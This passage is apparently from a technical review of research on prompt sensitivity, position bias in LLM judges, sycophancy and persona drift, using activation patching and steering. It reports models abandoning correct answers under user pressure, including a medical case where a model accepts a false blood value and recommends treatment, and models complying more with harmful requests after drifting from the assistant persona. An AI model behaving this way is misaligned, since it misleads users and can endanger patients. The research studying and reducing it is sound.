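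Liu and Chu also found that typing errors usually moved the hidden state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by replacing one to three words with synonyms. They attribute this to typing errors breaking words into unfamiliar tokens.

### A wrong number written late in the model

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, traced a single error in much more detail. Asked to count how often "apple" appears in a list of ten apples, Llama-3.2-3B answers 14. Yet a linear probe could recover the correct count from the residual stream at every layer after the embedding. (In these prompts, a longer list also means a longer prompt, so the probe may have picked up length instead of a count.)

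With the logit lens, Venkatesh followed the top-ranked number through the model's 28 layers. The MLP in layer 22 introduced 14, 10 replaced it in layers 24 and 25, and the MLP in layer 26 brought 14 back. Five wordings of the request gave these results:

| Wording | Top number entering layer 26 | Top number after layer 26 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Count the number of times…" | 10 | 14 | 14 |
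| "How many times does the word…" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| List first, then the question | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| "Tally the occurrences of…" | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| "Count 'apple' in:…" | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In the first two rows, 10 is the leading number on entry to layer 26, but 14 is the leading number on exit only for the first wording. Venkatesh concludes that the trigger lies before that layer. In a sense this has to be true, since the layer's weights are the same for every prompt and its output can differ only if its input does. The useful finding is that the leading number on entry doesn't reveal the relevant difference.

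Layer 26's MLP pushed towards the wrong answer under both wordings, by 1.75 logits under the first and 1.06 under the second, so this layer is not a simple switch either. The second prompt may have succeeded partly because the right answer started with a larger lead. The other three rows involve a different wrong answer, 8, which was already in place before layer 26. Under the "tally" prompt, it somehow disappeared in the last two layers.

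Removing the MLP's output in layer 26 moved the logits towards the correct count at all six list lengths tested, but the model still answered 14 for ten apples. Replacing the output with its average on lists of different words changed that answer to 11. Separating the apples with commas, line breaks or vertical bars corrected the answer to 10 and reversed the direction of the MLP's effect. None of these separators corrected the count in Llama-3.2-1B. The paper's results for Qwen2.5-1.5B conflict. One passage reports that commas corrected the count, and another that no separator did. Venkatesh mostly analysed one prompt per condition, so the details may not hold for other lists.

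### How the explanations fit together

A weak task signal explains failures in which the model does the wrong task, such as naming a country when the prompt calls for a company. It explains the counting errors less well, because the model replied with a number under all five wordings and so had apparently identified the task. Boosting heads that promote words like "count" might therefore not help.

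A large shift in the hidden state is a more general explanation, but it predicts less. Something inside the model must change for its answer to change, but large internal changes often happen without changing the answer. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) breaks a model's output down into contributions from combinations of input words. Between 60% and 80% of the important combinations were unstable across small changes to the prompt, even when the output stayed the same. As in the example with g and Δh, the direction of a shift must matter as well as its size.

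Some evidence also goes against the idea that paraphrases drift apart with depth. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) fitted transformations that map a model's activations under one question to its activations under another. The transformations also worked for paraphrases of the second question at most layers, and in the vision-language model LLaVA they worked better in later layers. Two sets of activations can keep the same structure while moving further apart, so this doesn't contradict the distances that Liu and Chu measured, but it makes those distances less worrying.

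The most specific explanation is that the wording activates a late component. Feature 3818 in MedGemma-4B is similar, although it sits halfway through the model. Such a component shows where a wrong answer enters, but something earlier must still activate it, possibly a weak task signal. In the apples example, one could copy activations from the successful "How many times" prompt into the failing "Count the number of times" prompt, one layer at a time. The earliest layer at which the answer changes to 10 would narrow down where the difference in wording starts to affect the answer.

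## Answers that depend on the order of the material

Language models change many of their answers when the same options or documents appear in a different order. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked four language models which of two summaries of a news article was better. Each model judged 1,200 pairs of summaries of similar length in both orders and had to pick a winner. Swapping the order changed the verdict in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b, the most consistent model, and in 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, the least consistent.

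In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary slot next to the article. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders in 52% of pairs, and whichever came second in 1%. When the article came after them, the figures were 7% and 26%. A judge choosing at random would reverse itself in half the pairs, but it would favour each slot equally often. Because the favoured slot depends on the layout, a fix that always moves attention away from the beginning of a prompt could make some layouts worse.

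Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks. On questions with at least three options, a model's accuracy was on average 16.7 percentage points higher when the correct answer had the best letter than when it had the worst. More accurate models changed their answers much less often.

### Hidden dimensions that track position

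In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce position bias by changing one number in each token's residual stream. They studied long prompts, where models often use information in the middle less well than information at either end. In their main test, key-value retrieval, the model receives a list of random keys and values and has to return the value of one key.

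Most transformers have position embeddings, which explicitly encode where each token is. The causal mask also provides information about position, because it lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The tenth token can attend to ten tokens and the thousandth to a thousand, and this difference is reflected in the residual stream.

Yu and colleagues assumed that the trace would include single dimensions whose values steadily rise or fall along the prompt, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. They ran each model on 2,000 random strings of 1,000 tokens and averaged the activations, so that the effects of particular words would mostly cancel out. They then fitted a curve to each dimension's values and kept the dimension if, in more than a quarter of the layers, the curve only rose or only fell. Finally, they scaled each of the ten smoothest candidates in turn and chose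 the one that gave the lowest loss on 100 retrieval examples. The search takes about ten minutes, while testing every dimension of a 7-billion-parameter model would take nearly three days.

The search found such dimensions even in a model without position embeddings. In Mistral-7B, the chosen dimension was 213. When the researchers stopped tokens 400 to 600 from attending to most earlier tokens, the dimension's value dropped sharply at those positions. Lowering the same tokens' position numbers by 200 had little effect. These results are good evidence that the dimension gets its values mainly from the causal mask.

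They also changed the attention mask during retrieval, in the early layers only, so that the pair containing the answer could not attend to earlier pairs. Attention to that pair rose in layers 15 to 20, and accuracy improved. The mask and embeddings in those later layers were unchanged, so the effect must have passed through the residual stream. But the change also kept the content of earlier pairs out of the answer's tokens, which may have made the right pair easier to find regardless of its apparent position.

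Directly editing dimension 213 avoids this problem. Yu and colleagues used a list of 50 pairs with the answer in the 26th, and subtracted 0.3 from the dimension on that pair's tokens in layers 15 to 20. The last token's attention to that pair rose above its attention to the first pair. Editing the 36th pair, which was irrelevant to the question, had the same effect, so the dimension affects how much attention a pair receives whether or not it is relevant. They did not report the same edit on a dimension unrelated to position, so it is unclear how specific the effect is.

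Theoretical work also links the causal mask to position bias. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) describes an earlier proof that, in a simplified transformer with only attention layers, cumulative attention collapses onto the first token as depth increases. Real models also have residual connections and MLPs, so the proof doesn't predict how strong their bias will be.

### Scaling one dimension

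A head's attention to a token depends on the dot product of two vectors: a query from the token that is reading and a key from the token it reads. Let f multiply the chosen dimension of an activation by s and leave the rest alone. For the last token, l, the method computes

q = W_Q f(h_l)

k_j = W_K f(h_j), for every token j

Position embeddings then apply as usual. Earlier tokens attend as before, and the information that the last token collects from each position is also unchanged. The method makes this change only in the middle layers, such as layers 10 to 25 in a 32-layer model, because changes near either end made the output unstable.

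Suppose two tokens have values of 0.2 and 0.8 in the chosen dimension. With s = 0.5, the difference between them shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3. With s = 0 it disappears, and with s = −1 it changes sign. Adding the same steering vector to both tokens would leave the difference at 0.6.

The table shows average retrieval accuracy with 140 pairs and the answer at five different positions.

| Model | Dimension | s | Before | After |
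|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2,393 | −1 | 55.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 4,283 | −1 | 71.0% | 53.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 2,393 | 0 | 20.0% | 31.1% |
| Vicuna-13B | 4,923 | 0 | 62.2% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 213 | 0 | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 1,665 | 0 | 82.3% | 97.5% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 1,081 | 0.2 | 79.6% | 92.5% |
| MPT-30B | 6,926 | 0 | 50.7% | 65.9% |

Six of the eight models improved by 8 to 15 points, but some of the gains came with lower accuracy on items at the beginning. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 94.6% when the answer was at the end of the list but fell from 77.6% to 63.6% when it was at the start.

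Llama-2-13B got worse at all five positions, even though the search had used the same task. Yu and colleagues list the factors they tried as 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1, so the search could not choose 1, which would have left the model unchanged. It may also have chosen a poor dimension. Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and the reported dimension is 2,393 for both 7B models but differs between the two 13B models. A misprint could also explain that difference.

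On questions about a set of 20 documents, average accuracy rose from 31.3% to 40.6% for Llama-2-7B and from 28.0% to 34.6% for Gemma. Mistral, Qwen1.5, Vicuna-13B and MPT gained between one and three points. When the researchers skipped the trial on retrieval examples and chose the smoothest dimension, accuracy fell below the unmodified model's, to 30.1% for Llama-2-7B and 26.5% for Gemma, so a dimension that tracks position closely can still be a bad one to scale.

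The side effects were mostly small. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, moved by less than 0.2 points for Vicuna-7B and Mistral. On LongBench, a collection of long-context tasks, no model's overall average fell, but Llama-2-13B dropped from 14.6 to 9.6 on questions that span several documents. Yu and colleagues note that newer models such as Qwen2.5 already score almost perfectly on retrieval, so these tests can't show whether the method would still be useful for them.

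### Heads and MLP units that favour one option

Answers to multiple-choice questions can depend on the order of the options because a model favours a position, a letter, or both. In *UniBias*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024) found components with each bias in Llama 2 7B. One attention head favoured the first option whatever its content, and some MLP units consistently promoted the letter A. Another head, number 29 in layer 16, attended mainly to the last worked example in a prompt, even after they reversed the order of the examples.

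The method treats an MLP's output as a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the input. It uses the logit lens to measure how much each vector or attention head promotes each answer label. A component counts as biased if it strongly promotes the labels, favours some over others, and does so by nearly the same amount on every input. The method sets the contributions of biased components to zero. It chooses the thresholds for these three criteria using 20 examples per label, picking the combination that makes the average label scores most even.

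The printed formula for the second condition cannot work because it adds up the label scores' deviations from their mean, and that sum is always zero. The formula is presumably missing an absolute value or a square.

Across 12 datasets, average accuracy rose from 67.1% to 70.5% for Llama 2 7B and from 72.5% to 75.5% for the 13B model. The gains on multiple-choice questions were smaller. On MMLU, the 7B model improved from 41.7% to 44.8%, but the 13B model only from 53.53% to 53.55%. Changing the choice, order or format of worked examples shifted accuracy by 8 to 26 points without the method and by less than 4 with it. Zhou and colleagues did not count how many individual answers changed when the answer options were reordered.

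*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) gives stronger evidence that particular heads cause position bias. In 41 open models that compared pairs of answers, switching off the heads most involved in the bias reduced it by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. The size of the study and the random control make this the best evidence so far for an edit of this kind, but roughly half or more of the bias remained.

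Attribution estimates a component's influence with less compute than removing it, but in the same study these estimates correlated at only 0.31 with the effect of removal. Anyone who looks for such heads by attribution alone could easily pick the wrong ones.

### Steering towards a balanced use of documents

A further group, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, used a steering vector to stop models from relying too heavily on the first of several conflicting texts. They ran the model on each text alone and averaged the activations to get μ. They also ran it on all the texts together to get c. After averaging both over a calibration set, they computed

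u = (μ − c) / ‖μ − c‖

and added u to the residual stream at every generated token. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 19.5% to 38.7% on questions that required tracking dates and from 24.8% to 37.0% on questions that required inference. Its summaries also drew more evenly on the texts. GPT-OSS-20B gained ten points on inference but less than one on dates.

Reduced position bias probably doesn't explain most of this. The vector also reflects the length of the prompt and the presence of a conflict. Another vector, which only strengthens the model's general reliance on the supplied texts, raised Llama's accuracy on dates to 34.7%, most of the way to 38.7%. Repeating the questions with the texts in another order would show whether the answers had become more consistent.

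Steering can also affect the order of the options a model writes. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (Tang, Duan and Cai, 2026), Llama-3.2-3B wrote multiple-choice questions, usually with the correct answer at A. Applying a steering vector at the second-to-last token of the question moved the correct answer to B in about 22% of cases. Shuffling the finished options is a simpler and more reliable way to change the answer's position.

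### Averaging over orderings

Running a model on the same material in different orders and combining the results can reduce order effects without changing its activations. Suppose a judge scores summary X 0.4 higher than summary Y for its content, and adds 1 to whichever comes first. X wins by 1.4 when it is first, and Y wins by 0.6 when it is first. Adding the scores from both orders gives X a lead of 0.8, because the position bonus cancels. With two candidates, this requires one extra run and always gives the same result in either order. By comparison, switching off heads in the judges removed at most about half of the bias.

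Fully cancelling the effect of order takes more runs when there are more options. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) cites a method for 20-option tasks, which averages over all 20 rotations of the list and corrects for label preferences. The method cut the flip rate from 33% to 14% and 18%, but needed 20 runs per question.

Ok and colleagues compared two methods that use less compute. Prior correction estimates how much a model favours each option letter regardless of the option's content, then divides that preference out. The other method asks each question twice, with the options in the given order and in reverse, and multiplies the two probabilities for each option. The results below cover benchmarks with at least three options.

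| Method | Accuracy range across letters | Pairs of models that swap rank | Change in accuracy | Change in share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | 15.4% | | |
| Prior correction | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Order and reverse | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| Both | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

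Both methods made accuracy depend less on the letter of the correct answer, but only the reversal reduced the flip rate, by about a third. Ok and colleagues explain this by showing that a common measure of letter bias is the product of two quantities:

spread of answers across letters = flip rate × unevenness of the flipped answers

Multiplying a flip rate of 40% by an unevenness of 0.05 gives 0.02, the same as multiplying a flip rate of 10% by an unevenness of 0.2. Prior correction mainly reduces the unevenness. UniBias may do the same, since it removes components that push towards the same label on every input.

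Averaging can also make a judge choose the wrong answer every time, as it would if the judge in the example preferred the worse summary's content. Mukherjee and Sitaram saw this on LLMBar, a test in which the worse answer looks better. Averaging over both orders lowered the judges' accuracy from 48.3% to 45.6%, because position bias had partly masked their preference for longer answers. It raised accuracy on the other seven benchmarks.

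Another option is to let the judge declare a tie. Zarei and colleagues did this and also had judges write an analysis of each summary before giving a verdict on each criterion, such as fluency. Disagreement between the two orders fell by 44% to 65%. But the judges called a tie in both orders in 51% to 67% of cases and consistently chose a winner in only 9% to 29%, so some of the improvement may be close to constant-answer collapse.

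### Sorting documents by attention

Attention sorting is a way to find the relevant document in a long prompt. It measures how much attention each document receives from the first generated token, moves the documents with the most attention to the end, and repeats this several times. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, tested whether the repetition is necessary only because position distorts the attention scores. They estimated the distortion from documents with little attention, corrected the scores, and sorted once.

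| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K | YaRN-Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| One sort | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| One sort, corrected | 94.8% | 55.8% |
| Five sorts | 95.5% | 70.7% |

For the first model, a single sort already put the relevant document almost at the end, leaving little to correct. For the second, which strongly favours late documents, the correction closed only 37% of the gap between one sort and five. That figure may be too high, because the settings were tuned on the test questions.

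The result is evidence against treating position bias as a fixed curve that one can remove from the attention scores. Moving a document also changes which other documents its tokens can attend to, so its attention score may change for reasons a fixed curve doesn't account for, although Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation. An automated research system designed and ran the study, which covers one benchmark and two models based on Llama 2. The study did not change the models' activations, so it doesn't show how well scaling a hidden dimension would work.

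## Answers that follow the user's opinion

Language models often answer a factual question correctly until the user mentions a different answer, and then agree with the user. This is one form of sycophancy, which also includes flattery. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, treat it as a consistency problem. They compare a clean prompt, which contains only the question, with a wrapped prompt, which adds a cue such as "A math expert usually answers (B)." If the cue doesn't affect which answer is right, the model should respond to both prompts the same way. Its answer to the clean prompt then serves as the standard, so nobody has to supply the correct answer.

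### How often models switch, and when they should

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, added a wrong opinion to multiple-choice questions and found that seven models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. This figure includes questions the models couldn't answer even without the opinion, so it isn't a flip rate. A model guessing at random would choose the user's answer 25% of the time.

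In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) counted only questions that Llama-3.1-8B still answered correctly when they swapped the answer options. On 32.8% of these questions, the model changed its answer in response to at least one wrong opinion from the user.

Users can also apply pressure after the model has answered. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) challenged the answers of two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 42% and 43% of cases, but the same challenges corrected only about 13% of wrong answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave in most often when the user expressed plain doubt ("Are you sure?"), and Llama-3.2-1B when the user said the answer had upset them.

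Wang and colleagues' models were influenced about as much by a self-described beginner as by an expert, which suggests that they weren't treating the user's opinion as evidence. But *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models also revise their answers towards other sources, especially those presented as reliable. When the user and an outside source supported different wrong answers, the models followed the outside source more often. Sycophancy may therefore be partly a normal use of context that gives the user too much weight. A fix that made a model ignore users altogether would also make it ignore useful information.

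### Replacing the activations with clean ones

Irpan and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the cue's effect on activations causes the switch. They ran Gemma 2 2B on the clean prompt, padded at the start to match the length of the wrapped prompt, and stored the activations. They then ran the model on the wrapped prompt, replacing its activations with the stored ones at every layer and every prompt token, and stopped patching once the reply began.

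| Activations patched | Avoids the suggested wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Layer 20 only | 65% |
| Every layer | 86% |

The remaining 14% is about what ordinary mistakes would produce. Without any cue, the model gets 39% of these questions wrong, so if its mistakes are spread evenly over three wrong options, it will choose any given one 13% of the time. Full patching therefore removed nearly all of the cue's influence. This was almost inevitable, because the model had little to attend to while generating its reply except the activations of a prompt without a cue.

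Patching layer 20 recovered only 16 of the 37 points, although that layer is about three quarters of the way through the model. If the patch covered every prompt token, all later layers started from clean activations, and the first word of the reply should have been nearly the same as without the cue. But each further word attends to the prompt again at every layer, and the prompt's activations in the earlier layers still contain the cue. The cue's influence is therefore spread across the prompt's activations at many layers, and it can affect the reply as the model generates it.

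Irpan and colleagues conclude that enforcing consistency at all layers is better than enforcing it at one. They don't report patching only a very early layer. By the reasoning above, that should work almost as well as patching every layer, because everything computed after the patch would be clean.

Wang and colleagues patched only the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, layer 32, and reduced sycophancy by 36%. Replacing that layer's output practically replaces the answer, so the result is weak evidence of where in the model the user's opinion takes effect.

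Like the patch to Feature 3818, these patches need a second prompt, so they can't be deployed directly. Real users mix their opinions with the facts of their question, and Irpan and colleagues consider it impractical to separate the two in arbitrary prompts. If another model could reliably remove the opinion, a model could answer the cleaned prompt without patching. The researchers used the experiment to estimate what training a model to reproduce the clean activations might achieve.

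### A few heads that carry the opinion

Chen and colleagues traced the effect of a user's stated opinion on the model's answer to particular attention heads. Their prompts ended with the words "I believe the answer is (", so the model's next token was its answer. The opinion could therefore affect the answer only through the prompt's last token, not through words the model wrote first.

They patched that token's residual stream one layer at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching in clean activations began to restore the right answer from around layer 12, but the answer could be read from the stream only from layer 17. As a control, they swapped the letters of two options without stating any opinion, which also changes the correct letter. Here, patching had almost no effect before layer 17. Something specific to the opinion therefore enters the stream several layers before the answer appears there.

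Patching four early heads lowered the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%, on questions chosen because the model had followed the user's opinion. Patching ten heads lowered it to 18.6% in Mistral-7B and 23.0% in Gemma-2-9B. Eight of the ten most influential heads in Llama stayed in the top ten when the opinion described the answer without using any of its words, so they don't merely copy a letter. Only four stayed in the top ten when the user asked "Are you sure?", which proposes no answer, so a repair aimed at stated opinions could easily not work against this kind of pressure.

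Switching a head off doesn't require a clean prompt. In Llama, removing a single head raised accuracy by up to 44 points when the user stated a wrong opinion. On questions without a stated opinion, removing any one of the ten heads tested lowered accuracy by no more than six points. The users in these experiments were always wrong, so the results don't show whether the model could still benefit from a user who was right.

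### Constant steering and useful corrections

Steering with a constant vector also works without a clean prompt. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Llama-3.2-3B abandoned 51.7% of its correct answers when challenged, and shifting selected heads reduced this to 25.0%. A system prompt telling the model to stay truthful reduced it to 37.5%, and shifting the heads in random directions reduced it to 42.7%. For Gemma-3-4B, steering reduced the share only from 40.7% to 34.4%. The percentages suggest a test set of about 164 questions, so Gemma would have abandoned roughly 35 of 86 correct answers before steering and 31 of 90 after, a difference that could be due to chance.

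In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) added a constant vector to the residual stream of larger models and measured how often the models took the user's side on philosophical questions. In Gemma 2 27B, a vector built to reduce sycophancy lowered the rate by 8.9 points, and one built only to make the model act as a sceptic lowered it by 9.6. In Qwen 3 32B, random vectors of the same strength also reduced sycophancy, so part of the effect in that model may come from disturbing the activations in any direction. To check whether steering had made Qwen disagree with everything, they tested it on 16 claims, half of them true. Under two of the three critical roles, it still gave the correct fact for all 16.

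A harder test is whether a steered model still changes its answer when it should. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a model abandons a correct answer under mere pressure and how often it corrects a wrong answer when given real evidence. Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned correct answers in 70.5% of cases and corrected wrong ones in 60.7%.

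Reducing unjustified switches in a model's answers often reduced justified ones too. On a fact-checking dataset, training Llama to resist pressure cut unjustified switches by 32.9 points, but it also cut justified ones by 48.9 to 53.7 points, depending on whether the evidence came as a reference note or as the user's own claim. Steering without training produced the same kind of trade-off. The heads and MLP units behind the two behaviours overlapped substantially, and their steering directions had a positive cosine similarity, so steering against one by a constant amount also steers against the other. Removing the shared part of the two directions before steering helped modestly, and only in some models.

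### Gated steering in medical question answering

A gate can limit the damage from steering by applying the vector only when it seems necessary. Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues tested this on MedGemma-1.5-4B and Gemma-3-12B in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026). In one example, a patient's record gives a blood value of 4.2 mmol/L, but the user insists that it is 6.2. The unsteered model agrees with the user and recommends calcium gluconate, while the steered model uses the recorded value and advises against the treatment.

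The steering targeted two behaviours, sycophancy and hallucination (stating things the record doesn't support). The two differ little here, because the hallucination tests also consist of a user asserting something false.

For each behaviour, they wrote pairs of texts that share a record and a question but end differently. One ending keeps to the record and the other gives in. They used 140 pairs to build the steering and followed these steps:

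1. Run the model on both endings, record every attention head's output, and train a linear probe on each head to tell the endings apart.
2. Take the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 for hallucination and 24 for sycophancy, switch them off, and keep only those whose removal affects the behaviour. In MedGemma, four hallucination heads are listed as an example of what remains.
3. For each remaining head, subtract the average output on endings that give in from the average on endings that keep to the record, and scale the difference to length 1.
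4. Train two detectors on labelled user messages, one for false claims and one for pressure. Each gives a number s between 0 and 1.

While the model writes its reply, the method changes each selected head's output to

h′ = h + α · s · ρ · σ · v

Here v is the head's direction, σ is how much the head's output normally varies, and ρ weakens the steering after the first few tokens. Tripathi and colleagues chose the smallest strength α that changed the behaviour while other models still rated the answer correct and fluent.

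The removal tests improve on SCS, which relied on probes alone. The probes may still have learned something superficial, such as whether an ending begins with "No" or "You are right". Small samples can also give misleading results. Aamir and Bin Adil built a direction for giving in from 52 replies to 13 questions, and it seemed to separate the two kinds of reply well, with an AUROC of 0.81. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) On questions left out of the calculation, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Tripathi and colleagues tested their steering on 200 patient records they hadn't used to build it, so overfitting can't explain their main results.

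### Results under pressure

Each test began with a neutral question about a record. The user then contradicted the answer four times, first without support, then claiming to have checked the record, then claiming to have checked it repeatedly and to be completely certain, and finally citing a doctor. Each model was tested in 600 conversations across three sets of questions (sycophancy, hallucination and both combined).

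| | MedGemma-1.5-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Steered model held out longer | 551 | 487 |
| Steered model gave in earlier | 12 | 48 |
| No difference | 37 | 65 |
| AUROC of the pressure detector | 0.942 | 0.841 |
| AUROC of the false-claim detector | 0.744 | 0.807 |

Unsteered MedGemma gave in at some point in 570 of the 600 conversations, so the improvement is very large. "Held out longer" includes cases where the model still gave in, but did so later, such as at the fourth challenge instead of the first. A smaller test with five challenges on ten records suggests that steered MedGemma usually held out to the end. It got a perfect score at every level except the last hallucination challenge, where it scored 0.9.

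In that smaller test, both steered models did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and open models with 120 billion parameters or more. But the test had only ten records, so scores of 0.9 and 1.0 differ by a single record. Tripathi and colleagues had also built the steering for this kind of pressure, while the other models had only a short, general system prompt.

The side effects on ordinary questions were small. The false-claim gate opened on about 4% of them and the pressure gate on about 2%, and the steered answers were nearly identical to the unsteered ones (similarity score 0.997). Steering made MedGemma take 1.85 times as long to run and Gemma 1.03 times as long. In Gemma, steering against one behaviour also affected the other, which may be related to its larger number of harmful cases.

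### What the gate adds

A constant shift moves the answers to the clean and wrapped prompts together, while a gated shift can move only the one that needs correcting. Suppose the margin in favour of the right answer is 3 on a plain question and −2 after the user objects, and that a full push adds 4. With an ideal gate, s is 0 on the plain question and 1 after the objection:

| | Unsteered | Constant shift | Gated shift |
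|---|---|---|---|
| Margin on the plain question | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Margin after the objection | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Difference | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Both shifts restore the right answer, but only the gated shift brings the two margins closer together. It also leaves the plain answer unchanged, so the experimenter can use a stronger shift without damaging ordinary replies. However, the gated shift fails whenever the detector misses a challenge.

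Tripathi and colleagues didn't measure this advantage. They compared their method with 16 others and with the unsteered models, but not with the same steering left on all the time, which would show how much harm the gate prevents. They also didn't compare it with a prompt telling the model to trust the record over the user, which would show whether steering is necessary.

The gate also opens when the user makes a legitimate correction. In 100 further tests, Tripathi and colleagues inserted a wrong answer into the conversation and had the user ask the model to recheck the record. MedGemma's false-claim gate averaged 0.993, which is almost fully open, and its pressure gate averaged 0.503. Even so, MedGemma wrongly rejected information from the record in only two cases, and Gemma did so in none.

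The steering may have done little harm here because it pushes the model towards the record, which contained the right answer in every test. If a doctor mentioned a newer result that wasn't in the record yet, the same gates would probably open, and the model might keep the outdated value. Ma and colleagues' test, in which the user supplies real evidence against the model's answer, would show how often this happens.

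## Drift away from the assistant persona in long conversations

Both a model's answers and its whole character can change during a conversation. Developers train chat models to play a helpful, harmless assistant, but the models can also play many other characters and sometimes shift into one without being asked, which is called persona drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes earlier work in which Llama 2 70B drifted from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself.

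In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in activation space that tracks this drift in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. In Qwen and Llama, they also used the direction to keep the model in the assistant persona, with a method they call activation capping.

### From 275 roles to one axis

The researchers listed 275 roles, ranging from "consultant" and "gamer" to "ghost" and "leviathan". They had Claude Sonnet 4 write five system prompts for each role, along with 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" This gave 1,200 replies per role (5 prompts × 240 questions).

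A second model judged whether each reply was fully in character, partly in character (still calling itself an AI) or not in character at all. To get a role vector, Lu and colleagues averaged the residual stream at the middle layer over all the tokens of a role's replies. They also recorded the model's activations when it answered the same questions as itself, with either a neutral system prompt or none. The Assistant Axis is

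v = (average activation as the default assistant) − (average of the fully in-character role vectors)

This subtraction would produce a direction even if the assistant were an ordinary role. But principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, found a similar direction without using the default assistant. The first component ran from roles like "bard" and "ghost" to roles like "reviewer" and "consultant". The default assistant was almost at the "consultant" end of this component but in the middle range of the others. The cosine similarity between the first component and the axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models.

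Steering showed that the axis affects behaviour. When told to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally replied that it was a language model developed in China. When steered away from the assistant persona, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

The axis doesn't seem to depend much on the exact list of roles. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt it for Qwen 3 32B from only 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. The rebuilt axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one.

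### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play human users in conversations of up to 15 turns. For each pairing of user and model, they ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects and measured how far the model's replies lay along the axis.

All three models stayed close to their usual position in coding conversations. They were also mostly stable when helping with writing, although Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because users asked for particular creative voices. The models moved much further from the assistant end in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three simulated users.

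Drift also depended on the type of message. Replies stayed near the assistant end after bounded tasks, technical questions, editing requests and how-to questions. They moved away from it when users disclosed emotional vulnerability, asked for writing in a specific voice, or pressed the model to reflect on itself or describe its experiences.

An embedding of the user's latest message (a vector representing its meaning) predicted 53% to 77% of the variance in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message, not on its previous position. If so, "drift" is slightly misleading, because the model may just be responding to increasingly personal messages.

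These figures are inconclusive. The embedding of a coding question is easy to distinguish from that of a confession, so differences between the four subjects could account for much of the first figure. Sending the same message after different conversations would be a more direct test.

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect of emotional messages in smaller models. It identified SAE features that separate the detached assistant from what it calls Immersive Simulation Mode, in which a model plays a character or tells a story. Strong emotion from the user sometimes activated this mode when nobody had asked for role-play, and the assistant became theatrical. Gemma 3 4B entered the mode immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns.

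To test whether a model complies with more harmful requests when it is further from the assistant persona, Lu and colleagues put the model in 2,750 starting states by combining the 275 roles with ten harmless questions, then followed each with 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). However, a position far from the assistant is not harmful in itself. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant, but only the demon was especially likely to comply.

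### Drift after long coding sessions

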